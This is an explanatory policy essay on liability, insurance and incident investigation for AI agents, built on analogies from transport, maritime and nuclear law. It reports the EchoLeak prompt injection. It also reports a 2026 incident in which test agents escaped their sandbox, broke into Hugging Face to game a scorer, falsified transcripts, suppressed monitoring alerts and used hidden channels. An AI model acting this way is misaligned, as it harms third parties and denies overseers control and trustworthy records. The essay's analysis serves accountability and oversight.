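Britain has passed a law to move responsibility from a driver to a company. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. The test applies to particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways but not in towns. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The entity must be reputable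 and financially sound. If nobody on board is ready to drive, a licensed operator can be made responsible for detecting and dealing with problems.

The "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who is able to take control but is not driving. Under section 47 of the act, this person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. They can still be guilty of being unfit to drive, parking illegally or failing to pay a toll. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the vehicle drives itself where it is not authorised to.

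If the vehicle needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand". It must give the person enough time to prepare, and it must keep driving safely until that time runs out. After that, the person is responsible as a driver would be. But the vehicle must still cope safely if nobody responds, and the person is not guilty of an offence that results from the vehicle's failure to cope. The supervisor in the invented ship accident had no such protection in the twenty seconds after the alarm. The act addresses the capability gap by making responsibility depend on a fair chance to take control.

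Most of this is not yet in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*). The government then consulted on the safety principles it will use to authorise vehicles. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), so there is no experience yet of how the division works after an accident.

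The think tank Interface proposed a similar division for AI agents in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which sorts agents into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user keeps most of the responsibility. Responsibility begins to move to the developer at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, the developer bears more of it than the user.

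The proposal rightly ties responsibility to control, but an agent gives its user more choices than a car does. A passenger chooses the destination, while the user of an agent also decides what it may read, which accounts it can use and whether it must ask before acting. Users can change these settings several times a day, moving the same agent between levels, so a fixed level for each product would often be wrong. The MASS Code avoids this by classifying each function separately. The tampering rule would also be worth copying, since a user who switches off the permission checks has taken back some of the responsibility.

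Another objection is that several companies may share the work. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for a law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, although one agent may now pass parts of a task to others built by different firms. Following the act would mean designating one entity for the whole system at all times. That works if one company chooses the other agents and can disconnect them. If the agents find each other online, there may be no such company, and the boundary between companies could become as dangerous as it was at Southall.

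The most serious difficulty is deciding what the authorisation would cover. A vehicle has a limited job, and the act's standard is a careful and competent human driver. No equivalent standard exists for an agent that might write a contract and then move money. A regulator could still authorise an agent for a stated task, such as matching invoices to orders, and compare it with a competent clerk. Outside that task, the developer would have made no tested promise about how the agent behaves, so there would be much less reason to relieve the user or the deploying company of responsibility for giving it the work.

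## Who would pay for harm by an AI agent that works across domains

Someone would have to pay for harm caused by an AI agent even if a regulator had authorised it for a single task, such as matching invoices to orders. Transport law starts from a known vehicle, but an agent can place an order, edit a database and direct a robot within a few minutes, and different laws may apply to each action.

### The law at the end of 2026

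The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely but that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

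While the manufacturer controls the software, it also stays liable for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of updates needed for safety. It can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

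EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary product liability laws. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

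The directive covers few of the losses that an office agent is likely to cause. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes its photographs, but a firm has none if an agent deletes its customer records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The invoice company also couldn't use the directive to recover €8,000 that its agent paid to a fraudster.

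The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. It had seen "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. But the AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, and fines do not compensate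 the people harmed.

In the United States, claimants rely mostly on state negligence and product liability law. Courts typically treat standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside strict product liability (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Several members of Congress want to change the law. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

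Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a suitable rule in strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting. Courts impose it because some danger remains however careful people are. The comparison is stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for one that matches invoices.

### Where fault is hard to prove

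Suppose the invoice company's agent wrongly reports to a credit agency that a supplier is insolvent, and the supplier's other customers cancel their orders. The loss is purely financial and the victim is a company, so the new directive doesn't apply. The supplier has to show that somebody was careless.

The accounts clerk approved the message along with a hundred others that day. The law would compare the clerk with a reasonable person in the same job. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a clerk who missed one wrong message may have done no worse than others would.

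The company that deployed the agent is easier to sue, because it chose the task and the permissions and should have records of both. If it let the agent write to outsiders without any check, that may be enough to show negligence. But if it tested the agent and trained the clerk, the supplier must show what else a careful company would have done. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot really predict. The company is also not liable for the agent's actions in the way it would be for an employee's.

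The developer knows most about the agent but has no contract with the supplier, and English law seldom makes a careless person pay strangers for purely financial loss. The agent may also behave differently when given the same input again, so rerunning the task might not reproduce the mistake.

A customer who deals directly with the company has a stronger claim. Haykel describes a passenger who bought full-price tickets after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a later refund. A Canadian tribunal held in February 2024 that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

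In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch thinks that scholars exaggerate these problems. He compares them with medical negligence, where courts already decide cases in which the patient might have got worse anyway. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so claimants under American law would not have to show that a safer design was available. The proposal would help someone injured by an agent more than it would help the supplier, because product liability rarely covers purely financial loss.

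### A loss with no clear location

Transport lawyers have long dealt with goods that pass from one body of law to another. Suppose a 500-kilogram crate of machine parts, worth 20,000 SDR, travels abroad by lorry, ship and train under a single contract. When it arrives, the buyer finds the parts ruined by water.

The network principle applies the law of the leg where the damage happened. The treaties that most European countries follow limit the carrier's liability to 8.33 SDR per kilogram by road and 17 by rail. At sea, the limit for a crate this heavy is 2 SDR per kilogram. The buyer would recover 4,165 SDR if the water got in on the lorry, 8,500 on the train and 1,000 on the ship. If nobody knows where it got in, the principle can't determine the limit. German law then applies a limit of 8.33 SDR per kilogram, and anyone who wants a different limit must prove on which leg the damage happened.

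Under a uniform rule, one regime covers the whole journey. A 1980 United Nations convention would have set a single limit for journeys that include a sea leg, which for this crate comes to 1,375 SDR. It made an exception when the leg where the damage happened was known and that leg's law gave the owner more. Too few countries ratified the convention, so it never took effect.

Suppose a storage company asks an agent to restock floor cleaner. The agent orders a flammable solvent by mistake, enters it in the stock database as non-flammable, and instructs a robot to stack it beside the battery chargers. Two weeks later the solvent catches fire. The fire injures a visiting driver, whose losses from the injury come to €50,000. It also destroys the driver's own car, worth €15,000, and €300,000 of a customer's goods.

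| Action | Law that applies | Why it gives no full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the solvent | Sales law | The seller delivered what the agent ordered |
| Editing the database | The contract with the agent's developer | Outsiders are not parties to it, and it may cap what the developer owes |
| Instructing the robot | Product liability and negligence | The robot worked correctly, so the claim must concern the agent |

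The network principle works badly here, and more evidence would not help much, because the fire needed all three actions, each harmless without the others. Water, by contrast, enters a crate at one place, even if nobody knows where. If lawyers chose the robot's instruction because it came last, the driver could claim €65,000 under the new directive by showing that the agent was defective. The customer could not use the directive, which excludes property used only for business, and would have to prove fault or rely on the storage contract.

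A uniform rule could make the company that deployed the agent liable to outsiders for the whole task, whichever tools the agent used. The driver and the customer would each have one company to sue, and that company could then try to recover the money from the developer. However, the same rule would have to fit both a fire and a mistaken grocery order. OpenAI's Operator agent once spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, as Haykel recounts, and a loss that small doesn't require a new liability regime.

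A uniform rule could also weaken protection that victims already have. In England, people on the ground can recover damages from an aircraft's operator without proving fault, and they should keep that right if an agent is flying a drone. An exception like the one in the 1980 convention could preserve such rights. The uniform rule would set the minimum, and the law of a particular domain would apply where it gives the victim more.

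### The shipowner's bargain applied to agents

Maritime law limits a shipowner's liability, and the limit is very hard to break. In return, the shipowner carries insurance, which many countries make compulsory, and accepts inspection. A similar arrangement for AI agents would cap what the deploying company owes, require it to insure that amount, and let the insurer test the agents and examine the company's controls.

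EU countries could offer only part of this bargain. Under Article 15 of the new directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The new directive drops an option in the 1985 directive, which let countries cap the total for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. A European limit could still apply to claims outside the directive, such as those for the customer's ruined goods.

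A limit also needs a measure, and an agent has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction value | Easy to find in payment records | The solvent might cost €900 and the fire €365,000 |
| Number of agents | Reflects the scale of use | One agent with access to a bank account can do more harm than 30 that only read files |
| Permissions held | Reflects what the agent is able to do | Users can change permissions several times a day |

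Permissions are the best of these measures because they can give a figure for the largest likely loss. The invoice company's payment system releases at most €50,000 a day. If the company would notice a fault within five working days, the agent could misdirect up to €250,000, and the limit and the compulsory insurance could both start from that figure. A company that narrowed an agent's permissions would pay less for insurance. The possible loss from access to email or a robot is harder to estimate, and an agent may exceed its permissions. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so a measure based on the access they were supposed to have would have missed most of the danger.

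The objections to the maritime limit also apply here. With a cap of €250,000 and no rule like Article 15, the victims of the warehouse fire would recover about 68 cents per euro lost, and the company would have less reason to pay for a check on hazardous orders. Inspections by insurers might restore some of that incentive, but only if the insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. The report recommends that insurers test agents directly, as some already test a client's computer network by paying people to attack it. The tests would need to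 cover the agents as the client actually uses them, including any that work in teams.

Many insured firms may also suffer losses at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 900 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing €1 million in a year. It expects to pay €9 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than €18 million. But if the firms are divided equally among three models, and a fault in a model causes losses for all its users at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and at least €300 million in about one year in 34. The expected payout is still €9 million, but the insurer needs far more capital.

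### Exclusions and mutual pools

The insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, including claims under policies for professional mistakes.

Trout and colleagues find that most insurers' exposure to agents is "silent", meaning that it falls under older policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers and clients then learn what a policy covers only when they dispute a claim. An explicit exclusion is clearer, but a broad one can remove cover even if AI played a minor part, and a victim may find that the company at fault cannot pay. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb sell specialised cover, though Afroze describes the market as fragmented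 and expensive.

Afroze proposes mutual pools modelled on the shipowners' clubs, with separate pools for finance, health care and personnel decisions. Developers and deployers above a certain size would have to join, for example those using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from negligent members. A pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together the next $450 million, and reinsurers, who insure insurers, the rest.

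Members of such pools can share testing methods and put pressure on careless companies. Compulsory membership would also stop safer firms from leaving the pool to the riskiest ones. But a shipowners' club can expel a dangerous member, which would be harder if the law required membership. A club also pays what its member legally owes, and after a collision that depends on fault. A pool that paid without proof of fault would be closer to a public compensation scheme, and would need its own justification and a way to detect false claims. Afroze credits the clubs with large improvements in safety at sea, but gives no measurement that separates their effect from that of treaties and better equipment.

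In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests a mutual insurer for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. These companies can judge one another's systems better than an outside insurer could, and they would have money at stake. However, there are few of them, so each would bear a large share of the cost of any disaster, and they might hesitate to show competitors their failures. Dattani and Trout both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows.

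### Channelling claims to one company

Nuclear law goes further than the rules on tanker spills. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, victims can claim only from the operator of the nuclear plant, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. The operator is strictly liable and must carry insurance, and countries may cap what it owes. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed similar rules for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance.

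Channelling liability to one company saves victims from working out which of several companies made the mistake. Insurers also need to cover only that company for the largest losses, instead of every firm in the supply chain. The developer is the natural company to hold liable for a fault that appears in every copy of a model, because only the developer can correct it everywhere.

But unlike a nuclear operator, who runs the plant, a developer seldom decides what an agent does in somebody else's warehouse. If the developer alone were liable, the storage company would have less reason to keep the agent away from flammable goods. Helland and Tabarrok found similar moral hazard among aircraft owners. Companies that release their models for anyone to download would face a harder problem, since they cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as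 an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that even ordinary strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies to take over their customers' businesses.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that differences between the two technologies can be instructive, including the one critics often raise, that AI has uses throughout the economy while nuclear weapons are a narrow technology. That difference suggests channelling claims to whoever controls the activity, which for everyday harm is usually the deploying company. For an agent still being tested, it is the developer, as in the Hugging Face break-in, over which California is suing OpenAI.

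Exclusive liability would also conflict with the new directive, which lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the maker of a defective component. The directive makes an exception for nuclear accidents covered by treaty but not for AI. A European country could still adopt a less strict rule that makes the deploying company pay outsiders first and lets it recover the money from the developer. The driver and the customer would then have one insured defendant, and the developer would still have a financial reason to correct the agent.

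## Recording, reporting and investigating incidents with AI agents

A company that has compensated the victims of an agent's mistake can recover the money from the developer only if it can show what went wrong. Investigators need the same evidence to prevent a repeat. Airliners carry recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, but AI agents have no standard equivalent.

### What a recorder for agents would keep

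*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators would need. The table applies the main items to the invoice agent.

| Record | For the invoice agent | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The clerk's request, the developer's standing instructions and every email the agent read | Hidden instructions from a fraudster |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes while working out its next step | Whether it treated the fraudster's email as an order from the clerk |
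| Tool calls | Each payment it prepared, with the reply or error message | The step that turned the mistake into a loss |
| Permissions | The accounts it could use, and who granted access | Whether the task required that access |
| Software version | The exact model and settings, with a list of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |

Much of this is private, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask. They cite Anthropic's practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detects a breach of its usage rules. Some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. The MASS Code also sets a minimum of 30 days for keeping records. That may be too short for AI agents, because a wrong entry in a stock database may do no harm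 for months, while a ship collision is obvious at once.

The reasoning text is the least reliable of these records. It does not always match the process that produced the model's action, and training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can lead it to cheat without writing about it.

Ordinary logs are also easy to dispute in court. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that programmers design them for debugging, and that they do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. The paper proposes that each agent sign its messages and that a separate recorder seal them, so that any later change is detectable. Du and Chen's software then reruns the events without a particular message to see whether the harm would still have happened. The method assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

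EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates how investigators could use such records. In June 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out confidential data, even if the user clicked nothing in it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to customers.

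Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three categories:

- **System factors** are choices in training or design that affect every use. Copilot's filters neither caught the malicious instructions nor blocked the outgoing data.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation. An attacker had sent the email to a mailbox that Copilot could read.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or may have distinguished them and followed them anyway.

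Those two possible errors might require different fixes, and investigators would need the full inputs and the reasoning text to tell them apart. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but its public notices don't include these records, so outsiders cannot judge how good the fix is.

### Which reports are compulsory

Three laws matter most, and none of them keeps a report out of court.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Protection of the report |
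|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities must respect confidentiality, but courts may use it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Exempt from public-records requests, but not from use in lawsuits |
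| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The same as in California |

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), changed the timetable for sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter III, which include the rules on which systems count as high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For the uses listed in the act's Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before then. The delay does not affect the separate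 duty of providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it, if the incident causes death or injury. They must also report catastrophic harm, and any case where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The storage company whose agent caused the warehouse fire would not have to report it, because the company did not develop the model and the damage was far too small.

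New York's definitions are almost identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Because the reports are exempt from public-records requests, a journalist cannot use one to obtain a report, but an opponent in a lawsuit can still ask a court to order its disclosure. California's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general pass reports to other agencies. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office that receives reports must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act. Victims cannot sue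 under the New York act, but they keep any other legal claims they have.

California bars employers from retaliating against staff who warn about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. This helps an engineer who discovers someone else's dangerous decision, but offers less to one who wants to report their own mistake, as the aviation and rail schemes encourage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

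In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The test environment was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

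OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In its first account, it said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On 26 August it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face reported that the intruders had gained access to five customer datasets.

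OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on its premises over three visits and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

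Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. This differs from OpenAI's first account and matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive. The agents also tried hard to evade a check on their methods, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

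OpenAI had already had a warning. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service, which agents were also using to leave one another messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the service and approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. An accident investigator would ask who approved the restart and what they knew, much as Hidden asked about the signalling failures before Clapham. METR's inquiry concentrated on the agents' behaviour and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, or the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

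During the incident, agents also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Those cases were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that agents had erased other evidence. A recorder for agents therefore has to keep its records where agents cannot change or delete them. The agents also communicated through a service that nobody had intended for messages. A recorder that monitors only the official channel would miss such messages.

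Three people could not read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the team could not rule out that the agents had lied.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices,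 the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and pointed to the reports the company had published since July. But Bonta also cites OpenAI's publications, including its disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. These publications became evidence of what the company knew, as Air France's crew reports about icing did.

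The suit does not rest on SB 53. KQED reported that the act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the break-in had killed or injured nobody, had not caused catastrophic harm, and had happened during the kind of safety evaluation that the act excludes. The last reason is debatable, because the act excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would still have to show that any deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

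### Comparison with an air accident investigation

The table compares these two inquiries with an investigation under ICAO's Annex 13.

| | Annex 13 | METR's inquiry | California's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A public body, separate from courts and from the companies involved | No fee, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information | Independent of OpenAI, but trying to prove a violation |
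| Power to compel evidence | Unrestricted access under the rules | None | Subpoena |
| Protection of witnesses | Statements are protected unless an authority decides to release them | No legal protection | The ordinary rights of witnesses |
| Follow-up | A state that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days | Remedies were out of scope | A court could order changes |

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. Its dependence on developers' goodwill mattered more. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The NTSB can investigate without an invitation, so its investigators have less reason to worry about losing future access.

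Even so, METR's inquiry produced a detailed public account within about six weeks. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and invited the team back twice to fill gaps the team had pointed out. A subpoena might not have produced as much cooperation. California learned of many incidents that were not public, but it is using that information to seek penalties, which gives other developers a reason to volunteer less.

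### A permanent investigator

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A reader commenting on an online copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, proposed laws forcing companies to accept investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity.

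A law could give investigators of AI incidents the safeguards that transport investigators have. The investigator would have its own budget and could order a company to preserve its logs. The company could comment on a draft report but not change it. It would have to answer each recommendation by a deadline, and any refusal would be public.

The law would also have to separate reports from liability. Suppose the invoice company's clerk approves a fraudulent payment and reports it, explaining that 200 requests had arrived that morning. The employer could not discipline the clerk over the report, and the supplier could not use it in court, so the clerk would lose little by explaining what happened. The supplier could still sue the company and obtain the payment logs and any other evidence that existed before the report.

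Protecting a developer is harder to justify. A company has lawyers and may profit from the risk it is reporting, and complete protection would let it prevent damaging facts from being used against it by reporting them first. The same division could apply to its confidential reports, with courts able to see the underlying logs. The protection should not cover false statements to the public, which are the core of California's claim.

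Trade secrets are a common objection to outside investigation. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than 100. OpenAI also redacted some figures. METR judged that the redactions hid nothing else important to its conclusions. A permanent investigator could see everything and decide what to publish after hearing the company's objections. Some risk of leaks would remain, but the decision would no longer belong to the organisation with the strongest reason to withhold information.

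Detailed reports could also teach attackers how to repeat a break-in. Investigators could publish the causes promptly and withhold technical details until the companies concerned have closed the gaps. A central store of agents' logs would attract attackers, so leaving sealed copies with each company until an incident happens would be safer.

The number of incidents is a more serious difficulty, because investigators could not examine every deleted file. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated flaws from 2022 to 2026, and in 92 of them the system failed without any attacker. They warn that these records cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures went unpublished. Aviation also has too many incidents to investigate them all fully, so it reserves full investigations for accidents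 and serious incidents and collects the rest through reporting schemes.

Some incidents with AI agents should be investigated even if they do little damage. If investigators had considered only the harm at Hugging Face, they might have ignored the most important fact, that hundreds of agents had left their test environment and acted together. An escape from containment could trigger an investigation, as a near-collision between airliners does.

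Finally, no single regulator is responsible for AI agents. The warehouse fire could concern the authorities for workplace safety, chemicals and product safety, but none of them would necessarily examine the agent. The European Union has begun to centralise supervision. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, Alabama had already issued its own subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

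Existing investigators could lead where they have expertise, such as after an accident with an agent-controlled drone, with the AI investigator supplying specialists. The AI investigator would lead elsewhere and collect findings from all sectors, since the same model may be running in a warehouse, a bank and a hospital.

Annex 13 also provides a pattern for incidents that cross borders, because it gives the manufacturer's country a right to take part in the investigation. No treaty gives investigators similar rights over AI agents, so after a fire in a German warehouse they might have to rely on a developer in California to share its logs voluntarily.
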